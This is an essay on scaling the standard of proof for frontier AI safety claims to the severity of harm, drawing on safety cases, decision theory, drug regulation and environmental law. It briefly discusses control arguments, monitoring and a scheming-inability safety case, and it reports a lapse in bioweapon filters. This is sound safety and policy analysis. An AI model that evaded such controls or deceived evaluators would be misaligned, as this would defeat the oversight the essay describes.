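# Scaling the Standard of Proof for AI Safety to the Severity of Possible Harm

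## Standards of proof, safety claims and frontier AI

A standard of proof, such as those used in courts, is a rule about how convincing the evidence must be before someone accepts a claim. In AI safety, the claim is usually that a frontier AI system is safe enough to train further, to use inside the company that built it, or to release. A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, together with its tools and safeguards. On one view, such claims should be held to a severity-scaled standard of proof, under which the evidence must be more convincing the greater the harm would be if the claim were false.

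A developer might announce that its new model will not help anyone make a pandemic pathogen. Someone, perhaps a board or a regulator, would then have to decide whether the evidence is good enough, even though the tests are partial, experts disagree, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question.

Real developers make narrower claims than that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, distinguishes two levels of biological and chemical danger. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capability and judges, "with some uncertainty",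 that it falls short of CB-2.

The evidence behind the judgment is mixed. Specialists planned attacks with the model's help and scored its contribution from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked alongside experts in using language models for 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model closed much of the gap in expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the threshold because of weaknesses that included a shortage of new ideas and a tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

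### The claim, the risk limit, the confidence and the safeguards

People who argue about whether such cases are good enough often confuse four things: the claim, the risk limit it contains, the confidence that the claim is true, and the safeguards on the system.

The claim is the statement the developer asks others to accept, and much depends on its wording. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between an absolute claim (the system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved companies) and a marginal one (it is at least as safe as the previous version). Anthropic's CB-2 claim is about capability, and it could be true of a model that still gives a dangerous amount of help. In June 2026 Anthropic also placed the earlier Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2, while saying that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced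 attackers.

A risk limit is the highest probability or frequency of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept. The claim "The yearly chance of this harm is below 1 in 10,000" contains a risk limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a much stricter example, in which a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event killing 1,000 people or more is 1 in 10 million or higher. The CB-2 claim contains no such number, so a reader has to guess how much risk remains below the threshold.

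Confidence is the degree of belief, given the evidence, that a safety claim is true. Suppose the developer adds, "we are 95% sure of that". The 1 in 10,000 describes the system and the world it runs in, while the 95% describes how well the evidence supports the argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of confidence to a prediction of sun from a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have come true 19 times out of 20.

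The two numbers can move separately. Someone might be 99.9% sure that a system carries a 1 in 10 yearly chance of disaster, which would be excellent evidence about a terrible system. A small risk limit, for its part, is little comfort when confidence is modest. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the yearly chance is no more than 1 in 10,000, but that if the claim is wrong the chance is really 1 in 100. The overall chance could then be as high as

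$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006,$$

about six times the stated limit. Most of that comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong.

A claim can also stay the same while confidence in it drops. Anthropic described its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than its findings for previous models. A demand for "high confidence" means little unless the claim is specified, because a developer can become more confident by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues contrast the bold claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of a loss of a stated size is below some limit. The evidence may support the weaker claim much more firmly.

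Safeguards are the filters, access rules and monitoring around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has the stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards that allow general release. The CB-2 judgment concerns the underlying model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 but still restricted access to its more advanced biology capabilities. Those restrictions limit the damage if the judgment is wrong, but they don't make it more likely to be correct.

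Having a safeguard does not prove that it works. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A safety claim that relies on filters needs evidence first that they are running, and then that they work.

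### Burden, standard and default

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence falls short. The standard of proof is how convincing that evidence must be. The default is what happens when the evidence does not meet the standard, such as the developer not releasing the system. A rule needs all three. A strict standard protects nobody if the burden falls on critics who have no access to the model, and the burden has no effect on a developer that may release the system even after failing to prove its case.

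Common-law courts offer three familiar standards:

- On the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, which Americans call preponderance of the evidence, a party succeeds by showing that its claim is more likely true than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence, a US standard between the civil and the criminal one, requires a claim to be highly probable and the judge or jury to believe it firmly.
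- Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, leaves no reasonable explanation of the evidence other than guilt.

A developer that was 60% sure its model could not help start a pandemic would meet the civil standard of proof. Hardly anyone would want to approve a release at that level of confidence, though it might be enough to decide a dispute over an unpaid invoice.

The wording of a safety claim can imply a burden of proof or a default without stating it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level above "high" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. This is a weaker finding than confirming that the capabilities exist. Doubt counts against the system if being unable to rule out a capability is enough to trigger precautions, but in its favour if precautions must wait until someone demonstrates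 the capability.

### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries already have a format for meeting the burden of proof, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who may use it and under what conditions. The objectives define "safe enough", and should include any risk limit. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer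 has to argue that it is safe.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, which are easiest to follow with the pathogen in mind.

An inability argument is the claim that the model cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. Testers list the routes an attacker might take and devise stand-in tasks that anyone taking those routes would have to be able to do. They then train the model specifically to do the tasks. If it still fails, they infer that it could not help with a real attack. The main weakness is that attackers may think of a route the testers missed.

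In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable of causing the harm but claims that measures such as monitoring and access restrictions would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could help make the pathogen but reliably won't. However, its behaviour in tests may not carry over to use by millions of people, some of whom will try much harder than the testers did to get that help. In a deference argument, the last kind, AI advisers at least as credible as human experts vouch for the system. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these kinds roughly in this order as models become more powerful. Anthropic's position on Mythos 5.1 already combines an inability argument for new weapons with something close to a control argument for known ones.

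Some safety engineers criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a system after it is finished. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a record of test flights without a crash would be a poor substitute. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a way to approve a system without real scrutiny. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Writing a safety case also does not settle how strong the case has to be.

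### The severity-scaled view and its two rivals

Under a severity-scaled standard, the confidence required in a safety claim depends on the possible harm. Barrett and colleagues state the principle in engineering terms, saying that required confidence has to increase as a system becomes more safety-critical and that lower confidence can be acceptable where the possible harm is smaller. A developer might then need to show only that its model probably won't get a recipe wrong, but would need something much closer to certainty that it won't help start a pandemic. The requirement rises because a mistaken approval does more harm in the second case, and a short formula can convert that harm into a required level of confidence.

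Clymer and colleagues recommend a stricter risk limit, meaning a lower acceptable probability, for worse catastrophes. They cite the risk matrix used in aviation, which crosses five levels of likelihood with five of severity. A severity-scaled standard of proof instead requires more confidence that the developer has kept within the limit. A regulator could do both, but would have to make sure it did not count the same severity twice.

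One rival view holds that a risk is intolerable if nobody can quantify it, but this rule is too broad unless it is limited to catastrophes. Very few of a general-purpose model's risks can be reliably quantified, so the rule would reject a model for unmeasured errors in tax advice as surely as for an unmeasured risk of a pandemic. The rule is more appealing for catastrophes, because if nobody can put an upper bound on the chance of one, nobody can honestly say that the chance is below any given limit, and a developer should not benefit from that ignorance. Its defenders can answer that they mean it only for catastrophes, but then the standard of proof depends on severity, and they have accepted most of the case for a standard that rises with severity and is very strict for the worst harms.

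Others would apply one fixed standard of proof to every risk. This is predictable and easier to audit, and it gives developers no reason to lobby for a gentler classification. But a standard of "more likely than not" would let through the developer who is 60% sure about pandemics, and a standard near certainty would demand enormous effort over trivial harms. A better version fixes confidence at, say, 95% for every risk and tightens only the risk limit as harms get worse. This is a serious alternative, but the arithmetic above shows that once the risk limit is very small, nearly all the remaining danger can come from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong, which tightening the limit further does not reduce.

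A sliding standard of proof requires more of its users than either alternative does, starting with a ranking of harms. In a safety case described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind promised the avoidance of "severe harm" without defining it. The outside reviewers had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Even a clear definition may not suit every audience. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a harm threshold of $1 billion is far above what many companies that build products on frontier models would find acceptable.

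The view also needs defined levels of evidence, so that "stronger" has a definite meaning. Safety engineers have assurance levels, which are named packages of evidence and checks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar levels for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A claim gets full support if outsiders can rerun the test from public materials, and qualified support if reviewers can inspect the materials in confidence. If even confidential review is impossible, researchers may mention the result but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues think that researchers now provide less evidence where more is at stake. Researchers commonly publish code and a fixed test set for an ordinary image-recognition result, but may offer only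 a few paragraphs of prose, with no protocol, for a finding that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons.

A rule must then match each level of risk to a standard of proof. Industry standards for car electronics and aircraft software do this by specifying how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues knew of no equivalent for frontier AI in 2025, which left developers to decide for themselves how much was enough. The gap remained when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have triggered the threshold. A developer that doesn't answer that question before testing can decide how much evidence is enough after seeing the results.

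Someone also has to check the developer's argument, preferably someone with no stake in the release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. It wrote one review of the report as first received and another that accounted for expected changes, and it recommended the first to readers. Readers can therefore see how an outsider assessed the argument before the developer amended it.

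## Why costlier errors call for stronger evidence

Philosophers of science worked out the main argument for a severity-scaled standard in the 1950s, using drugs, vaccines and belt buckles as their examples. The best-known version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
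3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make ethical judgments as part of their work.

Rudner illustrates the fourth step with two claims from quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Someone could have equally good evidence for both and still be right to ship the buckles and hold back the drug. Rudner also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

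Ordinary statistics involves the same choice implicitly. Rudner noted that researchers who pick a 5% significance level are choosing how often they are willing to be wrong, and no theory singles out 5% rather than 1%.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Many philosophers had hoped that values could influence the choice of research topics without affecting how scientists justify their conclusions. Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues that values cannot be kept out of justification entirely. Douglas has also extended the argument to choices made before the final verdict, such as how to classify a borderline observation. A tester faces this problem when deciding whether a model's half-correct laboratory protocol counts as a success, long before anyone writes a safety case.

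When being wrong about a claim would be terrible, the claim needs more support before anyone relies on it, but the potential harm doesn't make it any less likely to be true.

### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), arguing that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to act on them. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor vaccinating children needs more assurance than a vet vaccinating pet monkeys, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will serve one of them badly. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet may then turn away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether to use the batch.

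Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.95 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and that such difficulties might show his view to be wrong, but he didn't think they could make Rudner's right.

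For a release decision, the two views lead to nearly the same conclusion. Jeffrey objected to accepting a hypothesis apart from any particular use, but not to asking whether it is probable enough for a specific act, and releasing an AI system is such an act. He compared such choices to skating on a frozen lake, where nobody can arrange to "fall in only part way" if the ice breaks. Refusing to release the system and waiting another month are also acts with consequences. Testers can give a board a probability, but the board still has to decide whether the safety claim is good enough to act on.

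A developer can divide a release into smaller steps, such as internal use, access for vetted customers and general availability. Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests that each step needs its own standard of evidence. The same evidence might justify giving a model to 50 vetted biologists but not to the public.

It also matters who decides whether the evidence is strong enough. If testers tell a board only that a model is "below the threshold", they have already decided how much doubt is tolerable, and the board can't revisit that decision without the underlying probabilities. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results.

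### The decision rule

Once someone has to act, a short calculation gives the bar. Let $p$ be the probability, on all the evidence, that the system is safe. Let $B$ be the net benefit of proceeding if it is safe and $H$ the net loss from proceeding if it is not, both measured against holding back. Holding back then has a value of zero, and the expected value of proceeding is

$$pB-(1-p)H.$$

This is positive only if

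$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}.$$

In other words, the odds that the system is safe must be better than $H$ to $B$.

| Loss if unsafe ÷ benefit if safe ($H/B$) | Probability of safety must exceed | Chance of being unsafe must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | about 1 in 1 million |

A developer that is 60% sure its model is safe could justify proceeding only if the possible loss were less than 1.5 times the benefit. Raising the required confidence from 90% to 99.9% cuts the tolerable chance of error a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%.

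The law professor John Kaplan published the courtroom version in 1968. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a juror should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+D_g/D_i},$$

where $D_g$ is the cost of acquitting a guilty person and $D_i$ the cost of convicting an innocent one. This is the same formula with $D_i$ in place of $H$ and $D_g$ in place of $B$.

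Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, develops a standard of proof that rises with the punishment. If a 30-year sentence for murder makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the judge needs a probability of guilt above 10/11, or about 0.91. The standard rises because Günther lets the harm of a false conviction grow with the sentence while holding the harm of a false acquittal fixed. However, Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that high stakes make wrongful acquittals more troublesome too, and that multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the required probability unchanged.

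Severity-scaled standards face a real problem because the bar depends on the ratio of possible harm $H$ to benefit $B$, not on $H$ alone. If a new model offers a hundred times the benefit of the old one along with a hundred times the possible harm, the bar stays where it was. Anyone who wants it to rise has to argue that benefits don't keep pace with harms, and for catastrophes there is a decent argument that they don't. A developer that holds a system back can usually release it later, and its customers can use the previous model in the meantime, so $B$ is often only the value of having the new system sooner, whereas nobody can reverse a pandemic that has killed millions of people. But during an epidemic, for example, a few months' delay to a model that speeds up vaccine design could lead to many deaths.

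Both quantities also depend on what would happen if the developer didn't proceed. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, proceeding adds less harm, but probably less benefit too. Developers have an incentive to overestimate the reduction in harm and overlook the reduction in benefit.

Lawyers have long objected to this way of thinking about trials. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Laurence Tribe argued that the value of mathematical methods in court was greatly exaggerated and that they conflicted with other important values. Günther lists him among the critics who faulted Kaplan for counting only the harm from wrong verdicts, when a correct conviction and a correct acquittal might also differ in value. The version with $B$ and $H$ avoids that fault because each is the difference between the outcome of proceeding and the outcome of holding back. Tribe's concern about other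 values applies less to a product release because nobody is on trial.

### Prior knowledge, degrees of harm and delay

The bar applies to the probability of safety after all the evidence, including what people already knew about similar systems, so the starting probability matters a lot. To get from 50% to 99.9%, a developer needs test results that are 999 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. If it starts at 99%, it needs results that are only about ten times as likely. A developer that treats its new model as a minor variation on a harmless one therefore needs much less evidence from its tests, and a reviewer should examine that assumption closely. Kaplow makes a similar point about licensing decisions, where he thinks ignoring such background rates would be as strange as ignoring them when diagnosing a patient.

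A system can also be unsafe in many ways, which a single $H$ obscures. Jeffrey gave the general rule in a footnote: multiply the gain or loss in each possible case by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 1 unit with 99% probability, a loss of 10 units with 0.9% probability and a loss of 10,000 units with 0.1% probability. The expected benefit is 0.99. The expected loss is

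$$0.009\times 10+0.001\times 10{,}000=10.09,$$

and nearly all of it comes from the least likely case. Someone who set $H$ at 10, the more likely of the two bad outcomes, would calculate a bar of 0.91 and approve the release. The average loss across the bad cases is 1,009, which gives a bar of about 0.999, so 99% is not enough.

However, a false safety claim does not always lead to disaster. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 rather than the claimed 1 in 10,000, $H$ for that year is closer to a hundredth of the catastrophe's harm than to all of it.

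Waiting for more evidence is a third option, and it can be better than proceeding even when the system has cleared the bar. Suppose $H$ is 99 times $B$, so that the bar is 0.99, and the developer is 99.5% sure that the system is safe. Proceeding now is worth

$$0.995B-0.005\times 99B=0.5B.$$

If one more test could show for certain whether the system is safe, the developer could run it and proceed only if the system is safe. That plan is worth $0.995B$ minus the loss from delay, so waiting is better as long as that loss is less than about half the benefit. Real tests are less informative and justify less delay, and a test that could not change the decision justifies no delay.

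Sometimes nobody can defend any particular value of $p$. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst case. In its simplest form, the rule would forbid a release whenever $H$ was larger than $B$, however small the chance of harm. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of "extreme conservatism or pessimism". He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

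An unlimited $H$ also means that no system ever passes. As $H$ grows without bound, $H/(H+B)$ approaches 1, and no finite amount of evidence can bring $p$ to 1. The rule also can no longer rank systems, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss is as bad as an even chance of one. Whether a severity-scaled standard amounts to a ban on systems with any risk of extinction depends partly on whether $H$ can have a finite value for extinction.

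### How the bar changes conduct

Kaplow has a deeper objection to basing standards of proof on the probabilities and error costs in the case at hand. A court's standard affects what people do before they get to court. If courts require less evidence to hold someone liable, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless acts that a judge might mistake for harmful ones. Kaplow thinks the best standard depends on the size of those two effects, which have little to do with how likely a particular defendant is to have done something wrong.

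He uses an example to show how a record of verdicts can mislead. Police ticket parked cars at random, and a court upholds half the tickets by tossing a coin. Drivers gain nothing by paying the meter, so nobody pays. Every ticket the court upholds is therefore correct, and the court never punishes an innocent driver, even though the system is useless.

Release decisions are closer to another kind of case Kaplow considers, in which an authority decides whether to permit future conduct. His examples include driving licences, drug approvals and company mergers. He thinks something like the $H/(H+B)$ calculation is broadly right for these cases. An examiner, for instance, should set a different bar for people who want to drive vehicles carrying hazardous substances than for those who want an ordinary licence. But in many of these cases people anticipate the decision, so it also affects what they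 do beforehand. A drug company that expects a refusal may never develop the drug.

AI developers would anticipate a standard as well. A strict bar for release might push them to design safer systems and gather evidence earlier. It might also lead them to drop harmless products that would be expensive to prove safe, or to keep a dangerous system for internal use if the bar covered only public release. The calculation omits these effects because it treats the system before the board as given. It is a good guide for a board making one decision, but a regulator writing a standard for a whole industry would also need to estimate how the standard would change developers' conduct.

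### Varying the bar in drug trials

Drug trials conventionally allow an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The result was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the conventional limit, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention.

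*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, shows where such figures come from. It measures harm as lost health per patient, from 0 for none to 1 for death. Using national data on harm from medical treatment, it puts the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects at 0.07. The harm of rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease, 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. If $H$ is 0.07 and $B$ is the severity of the disease, $H/(H+B)$ implies that a regulator should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if the probability that it works is above about 9%, but a prostate cancer drug only if the probability is above about 58%.

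So severity lowers the standard of proof for the drug but raises it for an AI system that might start a pandemic, even though the same rule applies to both. A deadly disease makes refusing the drug more harmful, which adds to $B$, while a possible pandemic adds to $H$. The cases also differ ethically, because a patient who takes a failed cancer drug could have benefited from it and had some choice in taking it, while most victims of a pandemic would have had no say in the system's release.

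Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted the harm of delaying effective drugs. In their model, for every 1,000 patients in each arm of a trial, the delay does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug. The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug therefore had only 1,027 patients in each arm, compared with 2,414 for a prostate cancer drug.

The exact figures are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed even odds that a new drug works, and when they raised this to 60% for pancreatic cancer, the best false-positive rate rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. They also used a single figure for side effects across all 25 diseases. The direction of the result is much more credible than the precise values. These calculations were also for diseases with good statistics, and nobody has comparable statistics for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened.

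The false-positive rate is still central to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates drugs. *Toward Patient-Centered Drug Approval for Treatment of Rare Diseases*, a commentary on the FDA's methods, argues that ordinary hypothesis testing ignores how much patients lose from each kind of error. The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with prior information. But according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design approach the draft proposes is to calibrate these trials to the false-positive rate.

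People also disagree about how serious each error would be, and someone has to decide. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a drug company facing lawsuits does. They suggest that an advisory board of patients' representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, companies and others, estimate the seriousness of each error while the FDA keeps the final decision, so that no one party can manipulate the process. A developer that estimated $H$ and $B$ for its own release would face no such check.

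## Who must prove what, and what happens without proof

A higher standard of proof protects the public only if the developer must prove its system safe, because it then stops more systems. If an authority must prove the system unsafe, a higher standard lets more systems through. The table uses "more likely than not" as the low standard and 99% as the high one.

| | Low standard | High standard |
|---|---|---|
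| **Developer must prove the system safe** | Goes ahead if the probability that it is safe is above 50% | Goes ahead only if that probability is above 99% |
| **Authority must prove the system unsafe** | Goes ahead unless the probability that it is unsafe is above 50% | Goes ahead unless that probability is above 99% |

A model that is 60% likely to be safe goes ahead in three of the four boxes. Only a developer who must meet the high standard has to hold it back. If the authority must meet the high standard, even a model that is 95% likely to be unsafe goes ahead.

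At the low standard, the burden of proof decides only the cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. At 99%, it decides every case where the probability of safety is between 1% and 99%, a range that can include most serious disagreements about frontier AI.

An authority can bear the burden of proof and still protect the public if the standard it must meet is low enough. Requiring a developer to show that its system is 99% likely to be safe is arithmetically the same as letting an authority stop the system by showing a 1% chance that it is unsafe. So as the possible harm grows, the standard has to rise for a developer but fall for an authority. If a law required "stronger evidence" in more serious cases without specifying who must provide it, the most dangerous systems could become the hardest to stop.

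The arithmetic applies only when somebody has gathered evidence. Without evidence, a developer who bears the burden of proof cannot release its system. If an authority bears the burden instead, it cannot intervene until it has found the money, staff and access to build a case.

### Drug approval

US drug law placed the burden of proof on manufacturers in two steps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013), Congress required them in 1938 to prove a drug safe before selling it across state lines. In 1962, after the tranquilliser thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects, Congress also required them to show that a drug works. These requirements apply whenever a manufacturer plans to sell a new drug, even if nobody suspects it is harmful.

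According to the FDA, the 1938 law did not specify which tests a manufacturer had to run, but officials could block a drug or delay it by asking for more data. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used that power to keep thalidomide off the US market. The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. It also required manufacturers to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug. Previously, they could sell it unless the FDA stepped in to stop them. Congress also told the FDA to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938.

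As a result, companies pay for trials they would otherwise have little reason to run. But putting the burden of proof on the right party doesn't guarantee the right standard of proof, since manufacturers also bear the burden for the cancer drugs that, by Isakov and colleagues' calculations, are held to the wrong standard.

### Chemicals under REACH

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, has a similar rule. Article 5 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have registered it. Registration is required for each manufacturer or importer that makes or imports one tonne or more of the substance a year. Companies must submit data on the substance's properties and hazards, and more data at higher tonnages. REACH therefore scales the evidence it requires, but mainly to the quantity a company handles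 and only partly to the harm the substance could do.

Many companies have registered their substances without supplying all the data. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency assessed 222 registration dossiers and asked for more information in 151 cases, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The Forum also reported that a German government study found compliant registrations for only 31% of high-volume chemicals. In 2024 the agency made 313 checks and sent companies 208 decisions asking for more data, the National Law Review reports. These checks focused on dossiers that seemed likely to have gaps, so the failure rate across all dossiers is probably lower. The exact rate is unknown because the agency has checked only 23.5% of dossiers, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*.

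These substances are on the market because the agency registers a dossier once it is formally complete and examines the quality of the data later, if at all. The "no data, no market" rule stops companies that file nothing but does much less to stop those that file poor data. An AI law could fail in the same way if it required developers to submit a safety case but let them release the system before anyone had read the safety case.

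The agency's latest five-year review, published in 2026, reports better dossiers, according to EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission website. But SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) notes that the review still lists poor data and late updates among the law's problems.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958, sets a risk limit of zero. If an additive is found to cause cancer in people or animals, regulators may not approve it for food, even if the manufacturer has excellent evidence that the risk is tiny.

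The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make an exception for four pesticides it had allowed as food additives when nobody had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it found that they did, but left the permissions in place because it considered the risk negligible. An appeals court ruled that this broke the law, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) summarises.

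The clause applied rather arbitrarily to pesticides. It covered a residue only if processing concentrated it, for example if ketchup contained more of it than raw tomatoes did. It affected perhaps 80 out of 8,000 pesticide uses, according to Environmental Working Group's *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*. For residues on raw crops, the EPA could also consider the need for an "adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply" (Mintzer and Osteen, 1997, *New Uniform Standards for Pesticide Residues in Food*). Strictly enforcing the clause would have removed only about 55% of the estimated cancer risk from pesticide residues in the diet, because it did not cover foods that have no processed form.

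Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the change to the 1992 ruling and a settlement in which the EPA agreed to phase out some fungicides. Food processors depended on those fungicides and asked Congress for relief. The new law requires a "reasonable certainty" that residues in both raw and processed food will do no harm. The zero-risk rule still applies to other food additives.

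### The Benzene case

American workplace safety law puts the burden of proof on the regulator. The leading case concerns benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980.

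OSHA had good evidence that benzene was dangerous, but little evidence about the danger at 10 ppm. In a study of 748 workers at two Ohio plants, seven had died of leukaemia, when researchers would have expected 1.4 deaths. But benzene levels at the plants had sometimes reached hundreds of parts per million, and OSHA admitted that it could not link the deaths to any specific level. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected that figure but did not give its own.

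In the lead opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was at least "more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk. Only two other justices joined that passage. A fourth, Justice Powell, agreed that OSHA had exceeded its powers by making industry prove a safe level, and Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on different grounds. Stevens also noted that Congress had put the burden of proof on industry in some other toxic-substance laws, so the case does not set a general rule against doing so.

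OSHA's burden was lighter than it sounds because it had to show only that benzene at 10 ppm probably posed a significant risk, not that it would probably kill any particular worker. Stevens gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might call significant. OSHA could also use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. An AI regulator would likewise find it much easier to show that a model probably carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe than to show that a catastrophe is probable.

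Even so, OSHA did not restore the 1 ppm limit until its rule *Benzene* (1987). *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that, between the two rules, about 9,600 workers breathed benzene at levels between 1 and 10 ppm and another 370 at higher levels. The burden of proof may not explain the whole delay, since the ruling left OSHA free to make the required finding and try again.

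### Arguments for and against reversing the burden

A producer usually knows more about its product than anyone else. An AI developer has the model, the training records and the usage logs, and can run experiments that outsiders can't. It also gains from going ahead. If the authority carries the burden of proof, the developer has a reason to avoid tests that might go badly, because a test it never ran can't be used against it. Shifting the burden to the developer makes a missing test count against the company that could have run it.

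However, REACH shows that putting the burden of proof on producers achieves little unless reviewers have the time and authority to reject producers' submissions.

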